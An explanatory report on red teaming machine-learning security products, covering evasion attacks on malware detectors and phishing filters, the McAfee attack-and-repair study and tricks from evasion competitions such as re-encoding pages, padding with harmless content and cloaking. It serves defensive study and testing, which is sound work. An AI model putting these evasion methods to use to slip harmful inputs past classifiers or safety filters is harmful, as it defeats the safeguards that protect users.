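# Human red teaming of machine-learning security products before release: how flaws are found and fixed, and how the work scales

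## What are machine-learning security products, and why are they attacked before release?

A machine-learning security product is software that uses a trained classifier to decide whether a file, message, command, image or prompt is harmful. A classifier sorts inputs into classes, usually two in these products, using a rule learned from labelled examples rather than written by a programmer. Antivirus companies, email providers, social networks and chatbot developers all run such products, and all face attackers who benefit when a harmful input passes as harmless and who rework their inputs until one does. A company that expects this can have its own staff attack the product before release and fix the flaws they find.

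This report uses four products as examples. A malware detector examines programs and documents and blocks the malicious ones. A phishing filter examines messages and blocks those that try to trick the reader into giving up a password or making a payment. A content filter checks what users upload to a platform for material such as violent images. A filter around a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, checks prompts and answers and blocks requests for dangerous help.

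Vendors turned to classifiers because the older method, signature matching, was too easy to evade. A signature is a stored pattern from a known attack, and a signature-based detector blocks whatever matches one. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) recounts how attackers evaded signatures with minor variations and designers added machine learning to catch the variants. In 2006, for example, spammers moved their text into attached images, which text filters could not read. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images, spammers added visual noise, and researchers then trained classifiers on the images' appearance. Image spam later declined, but Biggio and colleagues leave open how much the classifiers contributed, since the images also took more resources to make and send.

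### From an input to a verdict

A classifier works on numbers, so the product first converts its input into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. Each number is a feature. For a phishing filter, the features might include the number of links in a message and the age of the sender's web domain. A neural network computes the features itself, without an engineer listing them.

Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) publicly released data on 3.2 million files in *EMBER2024*, along with malware detectors trained on that data. Their software converts each Windows program into 2,568 numbers, including the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, the entries in its header, details of its digital signature and matches with 76 text patterns. A detector made of many decision trees then combines these numbers into a single score.

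A threshold then turns the score into a verdict. Biggio and colleagues write *x* for the feature vector and *g(x)* for the score; the verdict is "malicious" if *g(x)* is zero or more, and "legitimate" otherwise. Other thresholds can be chosen. If a phishing filter scores a message 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, it blocks the message at a threshold of 0.5 but delivers it at a threshold of 0.8.

Two measures describe how well this works. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. A lower threshold raises both, and a product that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, so the detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. The EMBER2024 detector catches 94.48% of malicious files at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its test set holds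 303,000 files of each sort, so it misses roughly 16,700 malicious files and wrongly flags about 3,000 harmless ones. Joyce and colleagues note that malware detection often requires a false-positive rate below 0.1%, so this is too many false alarms for many real uses.

### What a test score leaves out

Suppose a detector catches 99% of 10,000 malicious samples that a company collected last year. If next year's malware came from the same sources in the same proportions, one sample in a hundred would get through, and the company might accept that. But attackers have no reason to keep to those proportions. If they find one input that the detector keeps missing, they can send it 10,000 times, and the detector will catch none of it, even though it still catches 99% of last year's samples.

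An attacker may find that one input quickly. If each new variant independently had a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is about 63% after 100 variants (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 95% after 300. Real variants are not independent, because a detector that catches one will often catch similar ones. An attacker who makes changes blindly may therefore need more attempts than this, while one who learns from each failure may need far fewer.

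An evasive input is a harmful input that someone has changed so that the classifier labels it harmless, but is still harmful. Researchers also use the term "adversarial example", which *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however large or small the change. The attack success rate is the share of attacked samples for which the attacker obtains a working evasive input. It can be high even for a product with an excellent detection rate on old samples.

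The ordinary test assumes that the data a classifier receives in use resemble the data it learned from, an assumption Biggio and colleagues call stationarity. Attackers deliberately break this assumption. A larger test set does not fully solve the problem, because nobody can collect inputs that attackers have yet to invent and, as *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out, having people label every attack input is slow and expensive.

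In EMBER2024, a malware detector did much worse on malicious files that are hard to detect. Joyce and colleagues set apart 6,315 malicious files that were at first missed by all of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with many products at once. At least five unrelated products flagged each file a month or more later. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when the detector ranks every malicious file above every harmless one. The detector scored 0.9971 on the ordinary test files and 0.5722 on the 6,315 files mixed with the harmless files from the test set.

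Part of that difference may arise because this score tends to fall when malicious files are rare. They make up about 2% of the second mixture, against half of the ordinary test files. Rarity cannot explain the whole difference, though. In another trial, malicious files made up less than 1% of the mixture and came from malware families absent from the training data, and the detector scored 0.8992. So files that every other product had once missed were harder for this detector than files from families new to it, even though nobody had built them to evade it.

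### What the attacker knows

How fast an attacker succeeds depends partly on how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, such as the features, and a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Gilmer and colleagues add that a black-box attacker may also be limited in how many outputs they can request.

According to Biggio and colleagues, an attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained classifier's parameters, or the labels it gives to chosen inputs. They tested an attacker who knew the features and the algorithm but not the parameters. This attacker could train a substitute classifier on other data, find inputs that evaded it, and use them to reliably evade the real target. Hiding the parameters is therefore weak protection, and Biggio and colleagues warn designers against relying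 on secrets they may not be able to keep.

### Changing numbers and changing files

To evade a real product, an attacker has to change the file itself, and the file must still do its damage afterwards. Much of the research instead lets the attacker edit the feature vector directly. This is convenient, but products don't receive feature vectors from attackers. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022), a paper on Android malware, also observes that a feature vector can't be run.

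File size is one of the EMBER2024 features. Anyone can lower that number in the feature vector without changing the other features. But making a real program smaller requires removing something from it, which also changes the byte counts, may change the text patterns and header entries, and may stop the program from running. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the unplanned feature changes side-effect features.

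A function φ maps a real object *z* to its feature vector, *x* = φ(*z*). For software, φ has no inverse, because several different files can share one vector and some vectors belong to no file. An attacker who has calculated the ideal vector may therefore be unable to construct a program that produces it. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints on a change to a real object. The attacker must be able to make the change with the available operations. The object must keep its function, which in practice means passing a set of tests, since no general procedure can prove two programs equivalent. The object must also look plausible to a person who inspects it. Finally, the change must survive any cleaning the product does before classification, such as removing code that never runs.

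The function an attacker must preserve depends on the product. A phishing message must still persuade its reader, and a prompt must still draw the harmful answer out of the language model. The attacker can make large changes as long as the function survives, although much research on image classifiers assumes that the changes are small. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture heavily to get past a copyright filter. Viewers notice the cropping but tolerate it because they want to watch the match.

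Evasion is harder when the altered object must still work, as *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) stresses for malware in particular, but it isn't rare. Pierazzi and colleagues wrote a program that produced thousands of altered Android apps able to evade a well-known research detector and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) calls attacks on the real object "realizable". Only these attacks show a flaw that an opponent could use, so a tester who edits vectors instead may report weaknesses that no working file can trigger.

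### The attacker's private copy

Once a product is on sale, attackers can test it too. In *Defeating Machine Learning*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Klein and Peters (2015) considered malware detection from the side of an attacker who has a copy of the product but cannot take it apart. The attacker can alter a malicious program, scan it with the copy in a private laboratory, and repeat until a version passes, without the vendor learning of the failed attempts. The attacker can then be confident that the target and every other customer still run the same model, so the version that passed will work against all of them.

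The detector in their demonstration missed only 3.8% of malicious Windows programs in ordinary testing and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless ones, although it had learned from just 40,000 files, compared with 2.6 million for EMBER2024. Other evidence also supports the argument. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) notes that attackers can buy commercial antivirus software and compare successive updates to learn what it protects against. In 2019, researchers found a repeatable way to bypass the detector made by the security company Cylance.

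Klein and Peters, who worked for the security vendor BluVector, proposed giving each customer a different model by retraining each copy partly on that customer's own files. In their trial, any two of these models still shared about 46% of their errors.

The argument fits best where the customer installs the software. An email provider's phishing filter or a filter around a language model usually runs on the company's own servers, so an attacker cannot obtain a copy, and the company can log and limit attempts. The other half of the argument still holds there, because a great many users rely on the same model.

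A detector that attackers can evade may still be useful. Gilmer and colleagues point out that companies often deploy statistical malware detectors on the assumption that a motivated attacker can fool them, for instance to catch known malware families whose makers are unsophisticated. A company makes a mistake when it treats a 99% score on its test set as a forecast of how well the detector will perform against a determined attacker.

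### The loop

A red team is the group of people who attack a product on its owner's behalf in order to find its weaknesses. The term comes from military practice and computer security, where, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, security experts or members of an organisation plan and carry out attacks on that organisation's own systems. The product team consists of the engineers who build, repair and release the classifier. Before release the two teams work through a cycle:

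1. The product team validates the current version: it measures the detection rate and the false-positive rate on stored samples.
2. The red team looks for harmful inputs that get past this version, and checks that each one still works.
3. The product team repairs the product, for example by retraining the classifier on the new inputs, adding features or moving the threshold.
4. Both teams test the repaired version, with the old samples and with new attacks, and the cycle starts again or the company releases the product.

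"Validate-find-patch loop" is a descriptive name for this cycle, not an industry standard. Its closest published ancestor is probably what Biggio and colleagues call the proactive arms race, in which the designer models the attacker, simulates the attacks, builds countermeasures and repeats the process before deployment. In a reactive race, the designer instead waits for attackers to evade the released classifier, then collects their samples and retrains. Biggio and colleagues claim only that the proactive approach should force attackers to spend more time and skill on each new evasion. It cannot account for what the designer does not know about the attacker.

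In ordinary software, an engineer patches a flaw by finding the faulty lines and rewriting them. A classifier has no such lines to fix, and retraining it on one evasive input can change how it classifies others, so engineers have to test it again after the repair. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues still listed the equivalent of patching for AI systems among their open questions.

Gilmer and colleagues observe that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker goes first, because the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them. A vendor loses this advantage when it releases a product, since attackers choose their inputs after the model is final. A red team restores some of it by showing the vendor attacks while the model can still be changed. However, the vendor sees only the red team's attacks, and outside attackers will search for ones that work on the repaired model.

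## What does one full round of testing and repair look like?

*Malware Evasion Attack and Defense*, a workshop paper published in June 2019 by Huang, Verma and colleagues, follows one product through most of a round of testing and repair. The researchers attacked a malware detector belonging to their employer, the antivirus company McAfee, and then compared four ways to repair it. The paper doesn't show how McAfee routinely tested its products before release.

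### Validating the detector

The detector classifies a Windows program by its behaviour. A program uses Windows services, such as opening a file, by calling functions in the system's application programming interface (API). A log lists these calls, and each of the detector's 491 features is the number of times one function appears in the log, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models*, studied a similar detector at Microsoft and explained why a vendor would run a program to check it. Most malware arrives compressed or encrypted, so a detector that only reads the file often misses it. Once the program runs in a controlled environment and unpacks itself, its calls become visible.

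McAfee had trained the detector, a four-layer neural network, on millions of samples. The researchers received the finished model and 57,170 of the training samples, which McAfee had collected in January and February 2018. Almost exactly half of these were malicious. For testing, the researchers collected 45,028 other files from VirusTotal, 28,874 malicious and 16,154 clean.

They don't explain how they decided which test files were malicious. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, note that the antivirus products on VirusTotal often disagree about the same file, so researchers either trust one product or take a vote. Any labeling mistakes carry over into the measured rates.

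Before any attack, the detector caught 88.3% of malware and wrongly flagged 3.6% of clean files. That false-positive rate was far above the 0.1% that many uses of malware detection require. Huang and colleagues report these rates only in their later comparison of repairs, for which they removed duplicate files, so the rates may not be exact for the full test set.

### Attacking with full knowledge of the model

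The researchers began with a white-box attack, using a method from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). In that paper, the method succeeded 97% of the time while changing about 4% of the input features on average.

The method identifies the features that most affect the verdict. The network produces a score for "clean", *F₀*, and a score for "malware", *F₁*. For each feature *xⱼ*, the attacker calculates the gradient ∂*F₀*/∂*xⱼ*, which estimates how quickly the clean score rises as that feature increases. If the gradient is 4 for one feature and 0.3 for another, raising the first by 0.1 adds about 0.4 to the clean score, while raising the second by 0.1 adds about 0.03. The attacker raises the feature with the largest positive gradient, recalculates, and continues until the verdict changes or the attack reaches its limit.

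That limit depends on two settings. The first, θ, is the amount added to each chosen feature, and the second, γ, is the largest share of features the attacker may change. With θ at 0.1 and γ at 0.025, the attacker could raise 12 of the 491 features. The detection rate fell to 0.099, so 26,015 of the 28,874 malicious samples passed as clean.

Adding calls at random did not lower the detection rate, so a tester who added them without knowing which ones mattered might have concluded that the detector was robust.

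Huang and colleagues allowed only additions, because deleting a call might stop the malware from working. Stokes and colleagues also let their simulated attacker remove features, on the assumption that a malware author could rewrite the program to reach the same goal another way. They could not check this assumption on real programs, because their data set held more than 2.3 million files and most malware is packed or encrypted.

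The McAfee figure has a related weakness, since it counts altered feature vectors, and nobody built 26,015 working programs to match them. Ling and colleagues point out that the detector might still catch some of those programs if somebody did build them. For a program to match its altered vector, an increase of 0.1 in the rescaled feature would have to correspond to a whole number of added calls, and those calls would have to leave the other counts roughly unchanged.

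### Attacking through a substitute

An outside attacker would rarely have the detector's parameters, but could calculate gradients on a substitute model and try the resulting inputs on the detector. This works when the two models make some of the same mistakes, a property researchers call transferability.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) measured how often inputs crafted to fool one model also fool another, using classifiers of handwritten digits. The researchers trained five neural networks on separate sets of 10,000 images. At least 49% of the inputs crafted against one network also fooled another. Inputs crafted on other types of model, such as decision trees, fooled a neural network far less often, in one case only 0.82% of the time. Similar models therefore shared more weaknesses, although other types of target were much more vulnerable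 than neural networks to inputs from unlike models. The researchers also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries to each to train a substitute model. Amazon's classifier then misclassified 96.19% of their inputs, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. Attacking a digit classifier is easier than disguising malware, because altered malware must still run.

In their grey-box attack, Huang and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the 491 features but not the model or its training data. They used another neural network, with five layers, as a substitute for the detector. They increased only two features of each malicious sample according to the substitute's gradients, again by 0.1, and tested the modified samples on the real detector. Its detection rate fell to 0.147, so it missed 24,630 samples.

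This result looks alarming, but there are three reasons to read it carefully:

- The substitute's training set contained 57,170 samples, the same number that McAfee had supplied from the detector's own training data. If these were the same samples, as seems likely, the attacker had better material than a real outsider would have.
- The count of 24,630 seems to include malware that the detector would have missed anyway. If it missed 11.7% of the full test set before the attack, about 3,400 samples needed no change at all. Papernot and colleagues' formal definition of transferability counts only inputs whose verdict changes.
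- The white-box figure of 0.099 comes from changing 12 features and the grey-box figure of 0.147 from changing two. Huang and colleagues conclude that the grey-box attack is weaker because the attacker knows less, but these two numbers alone can't establish that.

A second grey-box experiment gives better evidence that the attacker's knowledge matters. The attacker knew which API calls the detector used but not how it converted their counts into feature values, so the substitute model recorded only whether each call appeared. The attack worked well against the substitute but poorly against the real detector, which still caught 69.51% of the altered samples.

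Huang and colleagues also measured the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between samples in the space of 491 features. The altered samples were closest to the original malware, and they were further from clean programs than ordinary malware was. This means the attack moved malware into a region where the detector gave wrong answers, rather than making it resemble legitimate software. The detector probably failed there because it had seen few examples from that region during training. This is encouraging for the defender, because such samples may be fairly easy to recognise once the team has some to learn from.

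### Editing a real program

The researchers then tried one attack on an actual program whose source code and log they had. They used the substitute to choose a change. A security researcher made the change by hand, adding a single API call to the source code, and ran the detector on the result.

The detector originally classified the program as malware with 98.43% confidence. Adding the call once reduced its confidence to 88.88%, and adding the call eight times reduced it to 0%.

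This small test answers part of the objection to the vector experiments, because somebody edited a program and the detector's classification of it changed. It also shows how people and software can share the work. The substitute identified the influential feature, and a person with the source code worked out how to change it. However, the test covered only one program, so we don't know for how many of the other 28,874 malicious samples the same method would have worked. Huang and colleagues expected the program to keep its function because the edit only added calls, but they don't report testing whether it still did its damage. Pierazzi and colleagues would check this by running the original and altered programs on the same test inputs and comparing their outputs.

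### Comparing four repairs

For the repair stage, Huang and colleagues wanted methods that would leave the detector's design, speed and accuracy largely intact. They tried four.

Adversarial training means retraining the classifier on evasive inputs with their correct labels. The team added some of the altered samples from the grey-box attack to the training data, along with ordinary malware and clean files. The new training set had 53,482 samples.

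Defensive distillation trains a second network on the first network's probabilities instead of on plain labels. The first network divides its raw scores by a setting called the temperature, *T*, before converting them into probabilities. If the raw scores for "malware" and "clean" are 10 and 0, the probability of malware is above 99.99% at *T* = 1 but about 55% at *T* = 50, the value used here. The second network learns from these softer probabilities in the hope that small changes to its input will affect its output less.

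Feature squeezing simplifies the input and runs the classifier on both the original and the simplified version. If the two predictions differ by more than a set amount, the product treats the input as evasive. The method relies on simplification having little effect on the prediction for a normal file.

Dimensionality reduction replaces the 491 features with a smaller number of combinations that capture most of the variation in the data. Huang and colleagues kept 19 combinations. The attacker then has fewer directions in which to change a sample.

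The results were as follows, with each figure showing the share of files that the detector classified correctly.

| Version of the detector | Evasive inputs | Ordinary malware | Clean files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0.304 | 0.883 | 0.964 |
| Adversarial training | 0.931 | 0.888 | 0.995 |
| Defensive distillation | 0.577 | 0.573 | 0.428 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.554 | 0.438 | 0.586 |
| Dimensionality reduction | 0.913 | 0.914 | 0.674 |

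The "evasive inputs" here are altered feature vectors, as in the earlier experiments. The 0.438 for feature squeezing is presumably a detection rate in the wrong column, because Huang and colleagues print it in the column for clean files but in a row for malware. They also give two figures for clean files after adversarial training, 0.995 in the table and 0.998 in the text. On the 5,090 clean files in this test, those would mean about 25 or 10 false alarms, respectively, compared with roughly 183 before the repair.

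Adversarial training was clearly the best of the four on this test. Dimensionality reduction nearly matched it on evasive inputs and did slightly better on ordinary malware, but it wrongly flagged 326 of every 1,000 clean files, too many for customers to tolerate. Huang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but did not test this.

Distillation and feature squeezing helped the detector catch more evasive inputs but made it much worse at everything else. After distillation, it wrongly flagged more than half of all clean files. When Stokes and colleagues applied distillation to their own detector, it reduced the number of successful attacks without a significant loss of accuracy. The McAfee result is therefore a reason to reject this repaired model, but only weak evidence against distillation.

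Comparing the four repairs at the same false-positive rate would have been fairer. A detector that flags more files of every kind will also flag more evasive ones, which may explain some of the gain from dimensionality reduction. A product team could adjust each model's threshold until all of them wrongly flagged, say, 1% of clean files, and then compare their detection rates.

The improvement on clean files after adversarial training also needs an explanation, since Huang and colleagues say the method normally reduces accuracy slightly. The added training data may have helped because it was more like the test data. The original detector had been trained on McAfee's collection, while the test files came from VirusTotal, and the team moved some of the test malware into the new training set. If the added clean files also came from VirusTotal, the repaired model had trained on clean files from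 the same source as the test set. The team could have checked this by retraining a second model on the added ordinary files alone, but they report no such comparison.

The starting detection rate of 0.304 is also odd. The attack that produced these inputs had γ set to 0.02, which allows changes to about ten features, yet the detector caught more of them than when the attacker changed only two. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend checking that an attack succeeds more often as its strength increases, because when it doesn't, the test often contains a mistake. Removing duplicates may explain the result here, since it would raise the detection rate if many near-identical samples had evaded the detector. In any case, the effect of the repair is the rise from 0.304 to 0.931, and it should not be measured from 0.147.

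### Testing the repaired detector

The study omits the most important test, which is a new attack on the repaired model. The 16,218 evasive inputs in the final test apparently came from the same grey-box attack as the ones used for retraining, with the same substitute model and settings. The 93.1% detection rate shows that the repaired detector recognised new examples of an attack it had been trained on. Carlini and colleagues warn that this kind of test is likely to overestimate robustness, because a model can overfit to the one attack in its training data.

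An attacker facing the repaired detector would train a new substitute and look for features that the detector still handled badly, rather than keep sending the old samples. Researchers call an attack designed around a particular defence an adaptive attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how researchers developed such attacks against thirteen published defences. For each defence, they read the original paper for possible weaknesses, studied the source code, and then developed an attack to exploit what they had found.

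For the McAfee detector, the obvious next step would have been to repeat the white-box attack using the repaired model's own gradients, starting with two features and adding more until nearly every sample evaded detection. This would have shown the team how much harder evasion had become. The team would also have needed at least one attack that doesn't use gradients. Carlini and colleagues explain that some defences make the gradients useless to the attacker without eliminating the inputs that evade detection, so a gradient attack fails and the model looks safer than it is.

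Huang and colleagues also don't report a much easier test, which is running the repaired detector on the program they had edited to lower the original detector's confidence from 98.43% to 0%. It was their only edited program, so it was the only direct way to check whether a repair based on altered vectors would stop a real file.

Huang and colleagues call their defence results preliminary and describe defending against a powerful adaptive attack as an open challenge. They also acknowledge that adversarial training works less well against attack methods other than the one used in training. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) later found in *REPLICANT* that the protection from adversarial training shrank as attackers became able to make new kinds of changes.

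### What the team should record

Several of the doubts about this study come from missing details, and a product team would face the same doubts about its own results a few months later. For each round, it should record:

- the version of the model, its threshold, and whether the team retrained it from scratch or continued from the old one;
- the source and dates of the training and test files, how the team labelled them, and how it dealt with duplicates;
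- what the simulated attacker knew, which changes they could make, and how often they could query the detector;
- the settings of each attack, with results at several strengths, including the attacks that failed;
- every working evasive file, the change that produced it, the evidence that it still does harm, and the detector's score before and after the change;
- the exact repair, including any ordinary files added to the training data along with the evasive ones;
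- the rates for evasive inputs, ordinary malware and clean files before and after the repair, on the same test files and at the same false-positive rate;
- the new attacks that the red team aimed at the repaired model, and how much time it spent on them.

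## What do people find when they craft evasive inputs by hand?

Unlike the McAfee researchers, someone who tests a product by hand usually has no gradients or substitute model for identifying the influential features, and so has to guess what the classifier relies on. To test a guess, the tester makes one change to a harmful input, confirms that the input still does its harm, submits it and checks the score. If the score falls, the guess was probably right and the tester takes the change further; otherwise, the tester tries another guess.

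A tester who makes three changes at once can't tell which one worked. It also helps to see the filter's score, not just its verdict. If a change lowers a phishing page's score from 0.9 to 0.2 but the filter still blocks the page, the tester can see from the score that the change is worth pursuing.

Testers often add harmless content, such as ordinary text, to outweigh the suspicious parts of an input. They also re-encode the harmful part, so that the stored file a classifier scans differs from what later runs or appears on screen. Another method is to change something a victim wouldn't notice, such as a program's header or a web page's hidden markup.

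### A tester's log

The antivirus company Kaspersky published a log of this kind of work after its staff entered the 2021 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC), a public contest to evade security classifiers. In the phishing track, contestants altered ten artificial phishing pages to get them past seven models. An altered page had to score below 0.1 to get past a model, and its screenshot had to match the original's exactly. Contestants could query the models but saw only the scores, and ties went to whoever made the fewest queries.

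Vladislav Tushkanov and Dmitry Evdokimov, the two data scientists on the phishing team, first considered training substitute models. But a rival had already reached the maximum score with 343 queries, and collecting training data would have taken far more queries than that. So they submitted some harmless pages to see how the models behaved. Three of the seven models passed them, but the other four gave even these pages scores well above 0.1. The models also returned scores quickly, which suggested that they processed a page's source code without displaying it in a browser.

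The team then hid encyclopedia text in a phishing page and also repaired and compacted the page's code, but the result passed only the same three models. Next they re-encoded the page so that only the visitor's browser would unpack it. One encoding got past four models. To test whether the last three were reacting to the unpacking code, the team submitted a nearly empty page that contained only this code. The last three models scored it at 0.19 and the other four scored it at 0.074, so the team concluded that the code was not the main problem.

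They next guessed that the models reacted to the mix of characters in the file. When they spread the encoded content through ordinary prose, nine of the ten pages passed all seven models. The tenth was too large, so they switched to a more compact encoding, which they had avoided because the original phishing pages often used it. It worked, and the team won the track with 320 queries.

### The contests of 2019 to 2022

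MLSEC ran every year from 2019 to 2022, with these tasks and results:

| Contest | Samples | Models | Check on the altered sample | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 malware | 50 programs | 3 | Same behaviour in a sandbox | Winner: 150 of 150 |
| 2020 malware | Malicious programs | 3 | Same behaviour in a sandbox | Winner: full marks |
| 2021 malware | 50 programs | 6 | Same behaviour in a sandbox | Winner: 196 of 300 |
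| 2021 phishing | 10 pages | 7 | Identical screenshot | Winner: 70 of 70 |
| 2022 phishing | 10 pages | 8 | Same appearance | Third place: 46 of 80 |
| 2022 faces | 10 photographs | 1 | Similarity shown but not scored | Winner: 89.999912 of 90 |

A sandbox is an isolated computer that runs a program and records what it does. In the malware tracks, an altered program had to leave the same traces in the sandbox as the original.

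In 2019, contestants had the code and parameters of all three models. One organiser's announcement, Endgame's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, warned that none of the models was fit for production. The organisers had set the thresholds so that the models caught every contest sample at the start, and at those settings two of them wrongly flagged more than half of all clean files. One of these two counted only evidence of malice, which was meant to stop attackers from lowering the score with harmless content.

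MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest* reports that about 70 people registered for the contest and 11 got past at least one model. William Fleshman was the first to reach 150 points, and another contestant did the same a few hours later. The organisers later said in Hacktivity's *Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2020) that a general method for getting past all three models was "not that hard" to find.

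The 2020 contest kept two of the three models secret. *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), by CUJO AI, the security company that co-hosted the contest, reports about 60 registrations but only five people who got working malware past any model. Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of the Federal University of Paraná won by re-encoding the malicious program and adding unused entries to its header. One of the models they defeated was their own entry in the defence track. The runner-up, who wrote Embrace The Red's *Participating in the Microsoft Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition*, relied on digital signatures and had set out that year to learn about machine learning. The organisers had recommended both the unused entries and the signatures to contestants beforehand.

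The organiser also submitted ten of the contest's files to VirusTotal. On average, 79% of the products there detected the originals and 62% detected the winners' versions. Adding meaningless data reduced detection to 65%. Repackaging the originals with ordinary compression software took almost no skill and reduced detection to 53%, which was at least as good as the winning entry's result. Ten files are too few to rank these methods, and VirusTotal doesn't show everything a product would do on a customer's computer.

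#### Simple tricks against algorithms

Kaspersky's malware team tried both approaches in 2021. It trained a neural network on public data, used gradients to choose new feature values, and built files to match. The files did well against several types of model the team had trained itself, but five of the six contest models still caught them, and the sixth was a poor detector that almost any change could fool.

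The team then experimented to find which parts of a file mattered, and copied those parts from a clean program. This earned about 180 points before anyone checked whether the files still worked. Many did not behave correctly in the contest's sandbox, and the team finished sixth.

Ceschin and Botacin won again with 196 points. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that they used 600 queries across six models, or about 100 files if they sent each file to every model. They had also won the defence track, and CUJO AI thinks that knowing their own detector gave them a slight edge.

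CUJO AI reports that contestants evaded the best detectors in fewer than 0.2% of nearly 90,000 submissions. That figure may overstate how good the detectors were. Each had to keep its false-positive rate below 1% on a hidden test set, but the winning detector flagged most of the ordinary clean programs that Kaspersky tried it on.

In the 2021 phishing track, what contestants tried evidently mattered much more than how often they tried. The leaderboard in CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) shows that four of the nine contestants scored the full 70 points, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The contestant in last place used 110,222 queries and scored three points. CUJO AI's own testers had needed about 5,000 queries for a full score, even though they knew something about the system.

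Kaspersky's score of 70 evasions came from essentially one idea. CUJO AI had expected a trick to work on either all the pages or none of them, so it made the models progressively harder to evade instead of relying on varied pages. A product team that counts evasive inputs can therefore greatly overestimate how many different weaknesses its testers have found.

For the 2022 contest, the organisers trained some of the phishing models on the page as a browser assembles it, after any unpacking. Gao, Ampel and Samtani (2024) report in *Evading Anti-Phishing Models* that the previous year's winning trick then earned them 20 points out of 80. The retraining did not stop their new trick, which had the same purpose. They covered harmless content with the phishing page, which needed no unpacking code. With harmless content from one popular website, 67 of the 80 scores fell below the threshold. But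 four of the ten pages failed the check on appearance, and the team came third with 46 points.

Algorithms did better in the face-recognition track. Contestants altered photographs of ten celebrities so that the model would recognise each as each of the other nine, and the model's confidence in the 90 results determined the score. *MLSec 2022* (2022), by Adversa AI, which set the task, describes the leading entries. Alexander Meinke won by pasting part of the target's face into the original photograph and then using a search algorithm to adjust the pixels. Zhe Zhao's team came second using gradients from substitute models. Niklas Bunzel and Lukas Graner came third by pasting and blending faces without such pixel adjustments, and scored less than 0.002 points below Meinke.

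Algorithms work well on photographs because a photograph, unlike a program, stays usable after small changes almost anywhere in it. The scoring also favoured algorithms, since a tiny gain could decide a contest. Meinke spent hours on a gain of 0.0005%, which would hardly matter to a criminal. Similarity to the original photograph did not affect the score, so contestants could make visible changes without penalty.

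#### When the check itself fails

The contests' checks on whether altered samples still worked were sometimes wrong. In 2019, the system accepted some broken samples and rejected some working ones. In 2020, an organiser introduced a bug while fixing another, and for the last five days the system accepted programs that crashed. Ryan Reeves appeared to have won until the organiser read his solution and noticed the bug. A red team can catch this kind of bug by regularly testing its own check with a few deliberately broken samples, which the check should reject.

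### Do real attackers use optimisation?

Contestants had clear rules and a steady supply of verdicts, which criminals often lack. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that real attackers prefer simple tricks and have little need for the algorithms in research papers. The paper grew out of a 2022 seminar where people from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". The team included researchers from Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence, and Hyrum Anderson had co-founded the contests.

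The researchers first searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's deployed phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing samples, so human experts had to sort them. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and found tricks that phishers had used for decades.

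This is good evidence that simple tricks still cause trouble for a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses anything better, because the sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about. An attacker's page that the detector confidently called harmless would not have been among the 9,000. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the claim in their title.

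They also base their argument on the time and money an attack takes. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones block attackers who send large numbers of attempts. Its response isn't immediate, so an attacker may not learn which attempt caused it. This makes a search that needs thousands of verdicts hard to carry out, though guessing also takes time. In the 2021 phishing contest, the team that used 320 queries was the last of the top four to submit its solution, while the contestant who used 608 was the first. Counting queries alone would make the slower attack look like less work. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

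Later work also describes easier methods. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, studied messages that employees at five companies reported over ten months, after every filter had missed them. To analyse them, the researchers had to build a tool that could overcome cloaking, which shows harmless content to automated scanners and the real page to victims. An attacker who uses cloaking doesn't need to fool the classifier, because the classifier never receives the harmful page. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of gradient-based evasion in real network intrusions.

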